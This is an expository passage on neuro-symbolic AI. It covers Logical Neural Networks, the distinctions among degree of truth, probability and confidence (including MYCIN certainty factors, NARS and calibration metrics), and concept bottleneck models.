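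In the standard LNN, the bounds limit a degree of truth. Riegel and colleagues also describe a variant in which the bounds limit a probability.

### Keeping a gate a gate

To stop training from turning AND into something else, Riegel and colleagues restrict the weights and bias. The weights cannot be negative, and every AND neuron must also satisfy two conditions:

β − αwᵢ ≤ 1 − α, for each input i

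β − (1 − α)(w₁ + w₂ + …) ≥ α

The first ensures that a single false input makes the AND false, even if that input only just counts as false and all the others are fully true. The second ensures that the AND is true when all its inputs only just count as true.

With α at 0.8, a bias and weights of 1 fail this test. Two inputs at 0.8 both count as true, but the AND comes out at 0.6, which does not. A bias of 1.4 and weights of 1.5 pass:

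| Inputs | Calculation | AND |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 | 0.8, true |
| 1 and 0.2 | 1.4 − 0 − 1.2 | 0.2, false |

An AND with more conditions needs a higher threshold α. With n conditions, α must be above n/(n + 1), so a rule with nine conditions needs an α above 0.9.

These restrictions prevent any weight from reaching zero, so training can never discard an irrelevant condition completely. Riegel and colleagues first suggest extra variables that relax the restriction as a weight shrinks. Their preferred solution is the tailored activation function, which leaves the weights free and recalculates f whenever they change. For a two-input AND with weights of 1 and α at 0.8, f joins four points with straight lines:

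| Weighted sum of the inputs | Output | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | both inputs are fully false |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | one is fully true and the other only just false |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | both are only just true |
| 2 | 1 | both are fully true |

If one weight falls to zero, the neuron passes on the other input. But a neuron with very unequal weights may stop behaving like AND. Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.2, and the heavier input is fully true while the lighter one is fully false. The weighted sum is 1, just above the new "true" point of 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the neuron outputs about 0.83 and counts as true although one of its conditions is false. Riegel and colleagues consider this desirable, because a low weight should mean that a condition matters little, but anyone inspecting the network has to read the weights as well as the word "AND".

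*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) makes the related objection that no neuron in an LNN corresponds exactly to one connective, because the weights can take any value in a continuous range. In the paper's own networks, a final "crystallization" step makes each neuron exactly a Łukasiewicz connective. For LNNs with restricted weights, the objection applies only to in-between truth values, because the restrictions guarantee the right answer when every input is clearly true or clearly false. The objection is stronger for the tailored function, which doesn't always give that guarantee.

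The tailored function also causes errors in the downward pass. It outputs exactly 0 only when every input is 0, so running it backwards from a false AND makes all the inputs false. In the earlier example, this would create a contradiction at "has feathers", because the animal does have feathers. Riegel and colleagues fix this by also calculating the bound with an ordinary rule of logic and keeping the looser of the two bounds.

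### Learning from contradictions

LNNs can learn from labelled examples like other networks, but they can also learn by reducing disagreement among their own bounds. The contradiction loss adds up, over all neurons, how far each lower bound exceeds its upper bound:

contradiction loss = sum of max(0, lower − upper)

A feathered dinosaur that laid eggs but was not a bird would violate the bird rule. The downward pass would raise the lower bound of "bird" to 1, while the upper bound stayed at 0 because the animal is known not to be a bird, adding 1 to the loss. Training could then lower the truth of the rule, reduce the weight of one of its conditions or, if the user allows it, loosen one of the facts. The loss is the same whether the rule or the fact is wrong, so it doesn't indicate which one to change. A network with all its bounds at [0, 1] also has zero loss because it contains no contradictions,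 but it is useless because it contains no knowledge.

Users can rule out unwanted behaviour by adding a formula that becomes contradictory whenever the behaviour occurs. The contradiction raises the loss, so training discourages the behaviour. Riegel and colleagues advise fixing the formula's weights, because training could otherwise reduce the loss by changing them until the formula has no effect.

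### Tables of objects

Many rules apply to all objects of some kind, as in "if x smokes, x has cancer". An LNN handles these rules by giving each neuron a table. The "smokes" neuron has a row for each person, with a lower and an upper bound, and the "friends" neuron has a row for each pair of people. When the network applies a rule, it matches the rows that refer to the same people and treats each combination as a separate proposition. A neuron for "every x" takes its bounds from the row with the lowest upper bound, and a neuron for "some x" takes its bounds from the row with the highest lower bound.

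The proof that the bounds settle does not extend to every network of this kind. A function such as "the number after x" can keep producing new objects, each of which adds a row to the table. The bounds in every row settle, but the table may never stop growing. Riegel and colleagues point out that no design could avoid this, because first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their relations, is undecidable: no procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows.

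### The first experiments

Riegel and colleagues tested LNNs on three existing problems. The smallest, "smokers and friends", starts with facts about which of eight people smoke, which have cancer and which are friends with each other. It also includes five plausible rules, some of which conflict with the facts. Training ran for 100 rounds and adjusted the starting bounds of both facts and rules. The loss penalised contradictions and rewarded bounds that were tight and stayed close to the original facts.

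The researchers compared the results with those of Logic Tensor Networks, an earlier method that also trains networks to satisfy logical rules. They then repeated the experiment with three more rules, generated from the data using a third method, Markov logic networks. The LNN figures below come from the versions that also adjusted the weights.

| Rule | Logic Tensor Network | LNN with five rules | LNN with eight rules |
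|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a friend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody is their own friend | 0.98 | [0.83, 0.98] | [0.56, 0.98] |
| Friendship is mutual | 0.90 | [0.96, 0.97] | [0.51, 0.95] |
| Friends of smokers smoke | 0.96 | [0.65, 1] | [0.65, 1] |
| Smokers have cancer | 0.77 | [0.57, 1] | [0.50, 1] |

The Logic Tensor Network gave "friends of smokers smoke" a score of 0.96 despite evidence against it. The LNN reduced the rule's lower bound to 0.65, low enough to remove the conflict. The eight rules initially produced 121 contradictions, 117 of them from two of the generated rules. No contradictions remained after training.

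This shows that an LNN can make inconsistent knowledge consistent, but not that the new bounds are correct, because the experiment didn't test them on unseen people. Adjusting the weights brought little benefit. The weights all stayed between 0.96 and 1, and the final loss for the eight rules was slightly worse with weight learning (0.461) than without it (0.429).

The Lehigh University Benchmark, or LUBM, tests whether a program can find all the answers that follow from a database. It describes an invented university and comes with 14 questions. Riegel and colleagues loaded a version with 102,707 facts into an LNN of 257 neurons. The bounds stopped changing after three passes according to the paper's main text and four according to its supplement. The LNN and Stardog, a conventional reasoning program, both gave every correct answer and no wrong ones, while Blazegraph and Virtuoso found on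 average 78 and 72 percent of the answers. For one question, the LNN and Stardog returned 7,790 results and the other two programs returned 5,916.

The researchers then inserted a false rule stating that people receive degrees from other people instead of from universities, along with a correct rule that nothing is both a person and a university. Conventional reasoners typically stop at such an inconsistency and ask the user to correct it. In the LNN, a contradiction appeared at the neuron for the false rule. After the researchers reduced that neuron's weight, the network again answered all 14 questions correctly. Assigned meanings made this possible, because locating the faulty neuron also identified the false rule. But the test involved a single error, and Riegel and colleagues acknowledge that finding it took no deep reasoning.

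The last test used problems from TPTP, a library of more than 22,000 problems for programs that prove theorems. Riegel and colleagues chose 937 problems about common-sense reasoning and removed those that used functions or equality, which their system did not support. Only 25 remained, and the LNN proved them all within seconds. They describe all 25 as difficulty level 1, a figure they took from the problems' file names. The result shows that the method can prove theorems, but 25 problems are too few to show how it compares with established provers.

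### Learning the rules themselves

In these experiments, people or another program had already written the rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) used LNN connectives to learn rules from examples. The user supplies a template with empty slots, such as "do this if P and Q", and a list of candidates for each slot. Training gives each candidate a weight and adjusts the connective.

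One task was to move across a grid to a target without hitting obstacles. The first slot could hold any of eight statements about obstacles, and the second any of eight about the target's direction. After about 20 training grids, the network had learned almost perfect rules, while NeuralLP, which computes AND by multiplying its inputs, needed far more grids. In the rule for going south, each slot had a non-zero weight on just one statement, so the rule was easy to read as "go south if the target is to the south and there is no obstacle immediately to the south."

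The slots are neurons whose meaning is only partly assigned. Before training, P means "some statement about obstacles", and after training a person has to look at the weights to see which statement it is. Sparse weights make this easy, but if training had spread the weight over five statements, P would have been a mixture with no simple name.

Sen and colleagues also tested their method on filling gaps in databases. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The method scored 0.819 on a database of family relationships, against 0.703 for the best rival. On FB15K-237, a set of 272,115 facts about people, films and places, it scored 0.307, against a published figure of 0.288 for the best competing rule-based system.

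Some of the learned rules make obvious sense, such as the rule that people speak the language of their country of nationality. Another rule predicts where a film was released from where a member of its crew got married. That rule may improve the score, but few people would accept it as a reason, and they can object to it only because they can read it. The system dropped bounds, an important part of the original design, and gives each fact a single truth value instead.

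### Applications and later designs

Most applications of LNNs use small sets of hand-written rules with adjustable thresholds. *LNN-EL* (2021) matches names in short texts to entries in a database. One of its rules accepts a match if at least one of four similarity measures exceeds a learned threshold and the entry is prominent enough. *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic* (2021) uses LNNs to learn rules for playing text-based games, and *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2024) uses them to predict diabetes from data such as blood pressure and age.

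Applications don't always use the bounds. *Utterance Classification with Logical Neural Network* (2023) describes a system for classifying mental disorders from what people say, with one AND neuron for each of four disorders. The system averages a neuron's two bounds before comparing the result with a threshold. This loses a distinction that matters in medicine, because a patient for whom the network has no evidence, with bounds of [0, 1], would get the same score of 0.5 as a patient whose evidence sets the value at exactly 0.5.

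LNNs also run inefficiently on ordinary hardware. *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured seven systems that combine neural networks with logic. The LNN spent 54.6 percent of its running time on neural operations and 45.4 percent on symbolic ones. Much of the delay came from moving data, because inference runs in both directions and the connections follow the irregular shapes of formulas. More than 90 percent of the values were zero. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers, so they do little to speed up LNNs.

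*Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to statements about what is necessary or possible. It keeps separate truth bounds for each "world", or alternative situation, and reuses the upward and downward passes. But none of its experiments needed the downward updates, which matter only when several formulas share parts. This backward reasoning is one of the most distinctive features of LNNs, and the strongest evidence for it so far comes from the original paper.

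Researchers still disagree about how to classify the design. *Predicate Neuron* (2026) puts LNNs among the methods that use rules as soft constraints on learning, and contrasts them with logic gate networks, whose neurons are only gates. An LNN combines features of several of d'Avila Garcez and Odense's four types. The formulas determine the wiring, as in a strong encoding, and the restrictions on the weights work like a hard encoding. The contradiction loss is closer to a soft encoding, because it encourages consistency without guaranteeing it.

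### What has to come from outside

An LNN cannot represent anything that its formulas leave out. Riegel and colleagues assumed that a user would supply the formulas, and even Sen and colleagues' method needs a template and a list of candidates. *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (2024), which builds controllers from LNN gates, notes that people writing such formulas choose the relevant features "by hand". People can do this for a university database or a medical checklist, but nobody knows how to write formulas for recognising a bird from the pixels of a photograph.

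Another obstacle is that the tables can grow very quickly with the number of objects. One of the generated rules in the smokers experiment involves four people at a time, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations for eight people and a trillion for a thousand. An LNN can save space by storing only the rows about which something is known and focusing on those relevant to a question, which kept a network with over 100,000 facts manageable. But Riegel and colleagues warn of a trade-off, because a long chain of reasoning may have to pass through rows that are still unknown.

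In 2020, Logical Neural Networks lacked functions and equality, which greatly limited what they could express. A user cannot write "the mother of x" without functions. Without equality, the system has to assume that different names always refer to different things, so it cannot represent the discovery that two database entries describe the same person. Equality appears in 77 percent of the problems in the TPTP library.

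Better engineering may relax some of these limits on what an LNN can express or compute. A deeper difficulty is that the neurons for simple propositions depend on their inputs for their meaning, as they do in KBANN. The "has feathers" neuron gets its bounds from a database, a person or another neural network, so its meaning is only as reliable as that source.

Suppose the bounds come from an image classifier that responds to hair as well as feathers, like the group of image features described earlier. Given a picture of a platypus, it would mark "has feathers" as true. Because a platypus lays eggs, the LNN would apply its rules correctly and infer that the animal is a bird, with bounds of [1, 1]. The contradiction loss would reveal the error only if the network also contained conflicting information, such as the rule that no bird produces milk and the fact that this animal does.

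## Degree of truth, probability and confidence

The LNN that classified a platypus as a bird ended with bounds of [1, 1]. The standard design treats those numbers as degrees of truth, which are different from probabilities or strengths of evidence. All three can go up to 1, so people easily confuse them and may read [1, 1] as complete certainty.

### What 0.7 can mean

Suppose a neuron labelled "the glass is full" outputs 0.7. If this is a degree of truth, the proposition is 70 percent true because the glass is 70 percent full, which can be known with certainty. If it is a probability, the glass is either full or not, and it should be full in 70 percent of the cases where the neuron outputs 0.7. If it is a strength of evidence, it measures how strongly observations support the proposition, with 0 meaning no support. A range such as [0.7, 1] bounds one of these quantities, and its width shows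 how much remains unknown.

Four simple cases show how these readings differ. In the table, evidence runs from −1 (disproof) to 1 (proof), and "full" in the probability and evidence columns means full to the brim.

| Case and proposition | Degree of truth | Probability | Strength of evidence | Range of truth values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glass filled halfway: "it is full" | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | [0.5, 0.5] |
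| A fair coin under a cup: "it shows heads" | 0 or 1, unknown which | 0.5 | 0 | [0, 1] |
| A sealed box nobody knows anything about: "it holds a feather" | 0 or 1, unknown which | no particular value | 0 | [0, 1] |
| Two equally reliable witnesses who disagree: "the animal had feathers" | 0 or 1, unknown which | about 0.5 | strong on both sides, 0 overall | lower bound above upper bound |

A range of truth values distinguishes ignorance from conflict, but it is the same for the coin and the box, even though we know that a fair coin lands heads half the time. A range of probabilities represents that knowledge, because it is [0.5, 0.5] for the coin and [0, 1] for the box.

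### Why the parts do not fix a probability

An AND neuron calculates its output from the outputs of its parts. This works for degrees of truth, where the designer can choose what "and" means for half-true statements, but it cannot work in general for probabilities. For example, if A is "the coin shows heads", with probability 0.5, then "A and A" also has probability 0.5, because it is equivalent to A. "A and not A" is impossible, so its probability is 0. The AND neuron receives the inputs 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so any fixed formula gives the same output for both and must be wrong for at least one.

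| Rule for "x and y" | Formula | A and A | A and not A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the smaller of x and y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | x × y | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Łukasiewicz | x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | 0 |
| Correct probability | depends on how the parts are related | 0.5 | 0 |

The minimum rule gives the correct value for the first statement, and the Łukasiewicz rule gives the correct value for the second. The product rule is wrong for both, though it would be correct for two separate coins, because their results are independent.

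If the numbers are degrees of truth, none of these answers is a mistake. Under the minimum rule, it is true to degree 0.5 that a half-full glass is both full and not full. The Łukasiewicz rule gives that statement degree 0, but it also gives degree 0 to "it is full and it is full", even though "it is full" is half true.

The minimum and Łukasiewicz rules do have a use in probability, because they give the upper and lower bounds on the probability of "A and B". If A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.6, the probability of both is at least 0.4, the Łukasiewicz value, and at most 0.6, the minimum. The exact value depends on how A and B are correlated, which can't be determined from their separate probabilities.

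### Bounds that enclose a probability

Riegel and colleagues built a variant of the LNN on these limits. Every proposition in it is either true or false, and a neuron's two numbers are limits on the probability that its part of the formula is true. The standard LNN uses one formula for both bounds of a connective, but the variant needs two. For OR, they are:

lower bound = the larger of the inputs' lower bounds

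upper bound = the sum of the inputs' upper bounds, or 1 if the sum is greater

Suppose a randomly chosen animal has feathers with a probability in [0.3, 0.4] and lays eggs with a probability in [0.2, 0.5]. The OR neuron outputs [0.3, 0.9]. The probability that the animal has at least one of these features is 0.3 if both probabilities are at their lower bounds and every egg-layer has feathers, and 0.9 if both are at their upper bounds and no animal has both features. A standard LNN with its bias and weights set to 1 would add the lower bounds and output [0.5, 0.9], which wrongly excludes 0.3.

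The variant also works backwards, from the OR to its inputs. Suppose another source establishes that the OR has a probability of at least 0.8. Since "has feathers" has a probability of at most 0.4, "lays eggs" must have a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which narrows its range from [0.2, 0.5] to [0.4, 0.5].

Riegel and colleagues proved a theorem about these bounds. An interpretation, as before, makes each simple proposition true or false. A probability assignment divides a total of 1 among all the interpretations, and a formula's probability is the total for the interpretations that make it true. The theorem states that if at least one probability assignment fits all the starting bounds, then for every formula σ:

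computed lower bound of σ ≤ P(σ) ≤ computed upper bound of σ

where P(σ) is the probability of σ under any assignment that fits. The proof goes through all 18 update formulas and shows that none of them ever excludes an assignment that fitted before. It follows that if a lower bound rises above its upper bound, no assignment fits, so the starting bounds contradict one another.

The theorem guarantees that the bounds contain the right answer, but they may be wider than necessary. With A at [0.5, 0.5], both "A and A" and "A and not A" come out as [0, 0.5], so the bounds don't distinguish the two statements. The guarantee also depends on the starting bounds, which can be wrong, as in the platypus example.

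### Certainty factors

Older systems attached a single number to each rule to show how strongly its condition supports its conclusion. The best known, MYCIN, diagnosed infections from hand-written rules. Its creators, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, used certainty factors, which run from −1 to 1. A certainty factor measures a change in belief, as Heckerman (2013) stresses in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, but people often mistake it for the level of belief.

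When two pieces of evidence with certainty factors x and y both support a conclusion, MYCIN combines the factors as x + y − xy. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. When the evidence conflicts, MYCIN adds the factors and divides by 1 minus the smaller absolute value. In Heckerman's example, liking parties supports "this person is an extrovert" at 0.8, and liking solo backpacking counts against it at −0.5. The combined factor is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If being an extrovert supports "does social work" at 0.4, that conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

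Equal and opposite certainty factors cancel to 0, which is also the value for no evidence. A single factor therefore can't distinguish the two disagreeing witnesses from the sealed box.

Shortliffe and Buchanan first defined the factors in terms of probability. A positive factor was the fraction of the distance to 1 that the evidence moves the probability, and a negative factor was the fraction of the distance to 0. Heckerman showed that, under this definition, the final probability depends on the order of the evidence. From a starting probability of 0.4, a factor of 0.7 raises the probability to 0.82, and a factor of −0.5 then lowers it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

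Heckerman's solution uses odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the simplest version, a certainty factor of 0.6 multiplies the odds by 4 and a factor of 0.5 multiplies them by 3. Together they multiply the odds by 12, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.85, close to MYCIN's 0.8. This evidence would raise a probability of 10 percent to 57 percent, and one of 50 percent to 92 percent, so the probability of the conclusion depends on its prior probability as well as the factor.

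The odds version also shows that MYCIN's rule assumes independent evidence. Multiplying the odds is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Two witnesses who read the same newspaper report would not be independent, and the rule would count their evidence twice.

### RAPTURE

Mahoney and Mooney (1993), in *Combining Connectionist and Symbolic Learning to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule Bases*, turned rules with certainty factors into a neural network called RAPTURE. Each proposition is a neuron, and each rule is a connection whose weight is the rule's certainty factor. A neuron combines its supporting inputs with x + y − xy instead of adding them, so it needs no sigmoid. If a rule has several conditions joined by AND, a separate neuron passes on the smallest of their values.

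Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on labelled examples. If the network still misclassifies some examples, RAPTURE adds inputs that help separate the confused categories. The finished network can be read directly as a list of rules with certainty factors, whereas KBANN needs a separate step to extract rules.

Mahoney and Mooney tested RAPTURE on the same 106 DNA sequences as KBANN. They split each rule into separate rules for its conditions, so that a partial match would still give some support to the conclusion. In one rule with three conditions, each condition received a factor of 0.536, so one match gives 0.54, two give 0.78 and three give 0.90. RAPTURE soon passed 90 percent accuracy and significantly outperformed every rival except KBANN, for which they lacked the data to test significance. Its results were weaker on other tasks. On soybean diseases, its early lead had disappeared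 by 150 training examples. On 115 patients from MYCIN's field, a standard network did significantly better at two of the training-set sizes and about as well at the others.

RAPTURE's outputs are not probabilities, despite its high accuracy. When there are several categories, training stops correcting an example once the right category has the highest value, whether that value is 0.9 or 0.3. Mahoney and Mooney also warn against interpreting the rules probabilistically. A factor of 0.45 from "sniffles" to "cold" does not imply a 55 percent chance that the person has no cold, because sniffles are not evidence against a cold.

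### Neurons that switch on at random

*Connectionist learning of belief networks* (Neal, 1992) describes networks in which the sigmoid calculates a probability. A belief network represents how likely different combinations of true and false propositions are. In Neal's sigmoid version, each neuron is either on or off, and the neurons have a fixed order. The sigmoid of a neuron's weighted sum is the probability that the neuron is on, given the states of the neurons before it.

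KBANN's bird neuron output 0.88 when both its conditions were true. In a sigmoid belief network with the same weights, the neuron would be on in 88 percent of the runs in which both conditions were on, and later neurons would receive a 1 or a 0 instead of 0.88. The probability of a complete state of the network is the product of the probabilities of each neuron's state, given the states of the neurons that feed into it.

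Neal also studied "noisy-OR" neurons, in which each active input has a fixed chance of failing to switch the neuron on. If two active inputs fail with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, both fail with probability 0.2, so the neuron switches on with probability 0.8. MYCIN combined 0.6 and 0.5 with the same arithmetic. Here the result is a probability because the network specifies what happens in every case and assumes that the failures are independent.

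Predicting later neurons from earlier ones takes a single pass through the network, but inferring earlier neurons from later ones is harder. Suppose "bird" is on with probability 0.1, and "feathers" is on with probability 0.9 if "bird" is on and 0.1 if it is off. Both neurons are on with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and "feathers" is on without "bird" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. These probabilities are equal, so if "feathers" is on, "bird" has a probability of 0.5. Large networks have too many combinations to add up, so Neal used Gibbs sampling. The program keeps the known neurons fixed and repeatedly visits the others, randomly resetting each one according to its probability given the current states of all the rest. After a long run, the share of the time that "bird" is on approximates its probability.

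These probabilities follow from the network's weights, which may describe the world badly. Training improves the weights by making the observed examples more probable, but it doesn't ensure that the neurons have recognisable meanings. Neal points out that the neurons need not stand for propositions that would make sense to people.

### Frequency and confidence

A probability of 0.5 can rest on a thousand observations or on none. Wang (2011) argues that one number is therefore not enough for a system that keeps learning, because it doesn't show how far new evidence should change a belief. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, describes the solution used in NARS, a reasoning program that gives each statement two numbers. If w pieces of evidence bear on a statement and w⁺ of them support it:

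frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

The constant k is usually 1. After one black crow, "crows are black" has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. After 10,000 black crows, the frequency is still 1 but the confidence is 0.9999. With no evidence, the confidence is 0 and the frequency is undefined. After 500 black crows and 500 crows of other colors, the frequency is 0.5 and the confidence is 0.999, so NARS can distinguish a large amount of conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

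NARS combines two independent bodies of evidence by, in effect, adding up the observations. If nine of ten crows were black in one place and three of four in another, the combined frequency is 12/14, or 0.86, and the confidence is 14/15, or 0.93. If some of the same crows may have been counted in both places, NARS keeps only the result with the higher confidence, to avoid counting them twice.

The pair can also be written as a range, which covers every value the frequency could take after k more pieces of evidence. For nine black crows out of ten, it runs from 9/11 to 10/11, or [0.82, 0.91]. An LNN's truth bounds can only tighten during inference, but a long run of white crows could move the frequency far outside Wang's range. Wang's course notes, *Artificial General Intelligence*, warn that high confidence means only that new evidence will change the frequency little, not that the frequency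 is closer to the true probability. Ten thousand crows from a single valley could give a stable but badly misleading frequency. This confidence concerns the statement about crows and is separate from confidence that a neuron's label is right.

### Calibration

Someone who reads a neuron's output as a probability can check it against what happens. A predictor is calibrated if, among its predictions with confidence p, a fraction p turn out to be correct. Suppose a network's "has feathers" neuron gives only two different outputs on 100 photographs:

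| Output | Photographs | With feathers | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 28 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 12 | 0.2 | 0 |

The neuron is calibrated at 0.2 and overconfident at 0.9. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and observed frequency, weighted by the number of predictions at each confidence level. Here it is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08. Real outputs take many values, so researchers first group them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. They also plot observed frequency against confidence in a reliability diagram, where a calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the same model can be overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others.

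*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ECE depends on the choice of bins and tends to overestimate the true error. This is partly because even a perfectly calibrated neuron will show gaps when a bin contains few examples, and the formula counts every gap as an error. Wide bins can instead make the ECE too low, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin may cancel out.

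A low ECE doesn't make a predictor useful either. Of the 100 photographs, 40 show feathers, so a neuron that always output 0.4 would have an ECE of 0 but couldn't be used to tell which pictures show feathers. It would have a worse Brier score than the original neuron, 0.24 against 0.196. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 improves the original neuron's score to 0.18. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of improvement to evaluate methods for correcting probabilities.

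A sigmoid turns any total into a number between 0 and 1, even in an untrained network, so its output is not necessarily a trustworthy probability. Larger weights alone can raise that number, as KBANN's bird neuron showed. Training with a loss that penalises wrong probabilities, such as the Brier score, can make an output neuron's values more accurate, but the improvement may not hold on new data. Ordinary training never compares a hidden neuron's output with the truth of any proposition, so there is no reason to expect that output to be calibrated.

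Even trained output neurons are often miscalibrated, and they can be overconfident or underconfident. Research from 2017 onwards found that image classifiers were overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer ones were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older network (86.2 percent against 81.8 percent) but had a higher expected calibration error (0.094 against 0.038).

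A correction called temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's error to 0.016. It divides the totals behind the final probabilities by a single number, chosen using examples kept out of training. But a correction fitted to clean photographs may not suit damaged ones. On the most heavily corrupted images, the same method left another network, EVA, with an ECE 0.034 higher than it had without correction. The benefit also varies between tasks. In *CalArena*'s nearly 2,000 experiments, corrections clearly helped image classifiers, but no method consistently improved older models that sorted tabular data into two categories.

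*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that language models generally predict the next token with well-calibrated probabilities after their initial training, but that the further training that turns them into assistants makes calibration significantly worse. One cause is that the reward models used in this training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. Developers rarely publish calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found none in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They add that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while the confidence it expresses in words is not, or the reverse, so each needs its own test.

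All these studies measured models' outputs, for which the correct answer is usually known. To calibrate a hidden neuron, researchers would have to choose a proposition, such as "this picture shows feathers", and collect pictures that people have labelled as true or false for it. They could then learn how often the proposition is true at each level of activation, even for a ReLU neuron whose output goes up to 40. Degrees of truth need a different check. If the proposition is "the glass is full", researchers have to measure how much water is in each glass, because the fraction of glasses that are full doesn't show how full any one of them is.

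## Symbols taught with labelled examples

Photographs that people have labelled as showing feathers or not can be used to train a neuron to respond to feathers, as well as to calibrate it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) described a general way to do this in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resize one hidden layer of an ordinary network so that it has one neuron for each concept on a list, and train each of those neurons to predict its concept. The rest of the network receives only these predictions, so a model that identifies birds has to predict features such as wing colour and beak shape, then work out the species from those alone. People have to annotate the training pictures, but they don't need to write rules for recognising feathers from pixels.

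### Training the concept layer

Let g be the part of the network that turns a picture into concept predictions, and f the part that turns those predictions into a final answer. The task loss measures the error in the final answer, and the concept loss measures the error in each concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual concept loss is −log p, where p is the probability the neuron gave to the correct answer. A "feathers" neuron that outputs 0.9 for a feathered animal has a loss of 0.11, while one that outputs 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. If g and f learn together, the total for one picture is:

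total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The designer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much the concepts matter. When λ is 0, the result is an ordinary network whose neurons have no assigned meaning.

Koh and colleagues compared this joint scheme with two others. In the sequential scheme, g learns the concepts first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes. In the independent scheme, f learns from the annotators' true concept values and receives g's predictions as input only after training.

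The sigmoid turns a concept neuron's weighted sum into a probability, but in the joint and sequential bird models, f received the raw sum, which can be any number.

### Birds and knees

The first experiments used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. They also used 36,369 knee X-rays, labelled with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The knee model had to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. For comparison, Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network and tried to read the concepts from its activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of many neurons.

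| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The concept layer did not reduce accuracy on knee images, but it reduced accuracy on bird images by a few percentage points. Image recognition has improved since 2020, so the comparison between rows matters more than the figures themselves. On knee images, the sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

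The low concept error on birds is weaker evidence than it looks, because a neuron could score well on "black wings" by recognising crows. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote, so if most crow pictures had the annotation "black wings", every crow picture received it, even those where the wings were out of view. The knee annotations did not have this problem because they described individual X-rays.

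Another test pasted each species onto its own type of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds and the joint model 48.2 percent. Concepts such as "black wings" are shared by many species and so appear against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting them.

### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can overwrite that neuron's value, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predictions with the values in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting concepts was more awkward in the bird model because its f took raw sums as input. The researchers set a concept to "true" by using a value higher than 95 percent of those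 seen in training, and to "false" by using a value lower than 95 percent of them.

Correcting all the concepts helped the independent model most, because its f had learned from true values. The same correction made a joint knee model with λ at 0.01 slightly worse, evidently because its f had learned to use something in those neurons other than the concepts they were named after. In the bird model, passing probabilities to f instead of raw sums made corrections more effective but raised the species error from 19.9 to 22.4 percent.

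These simulations assumed that the person correcting the model never makes a mistake. They also concern the model's predictions about a concept, and do not show whether bone spurs cause arthritis.

### Uncertainty about a concept

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) treats a sigmoid concept neuron's output, c, as the probability that the concept is present. A simple measure of uncertainty is then c(1 − c), which is 0.25 when c is 0.5 and 0.09 when c is 0.9. This measure is calculated from c alone, so it adds no information to the output.

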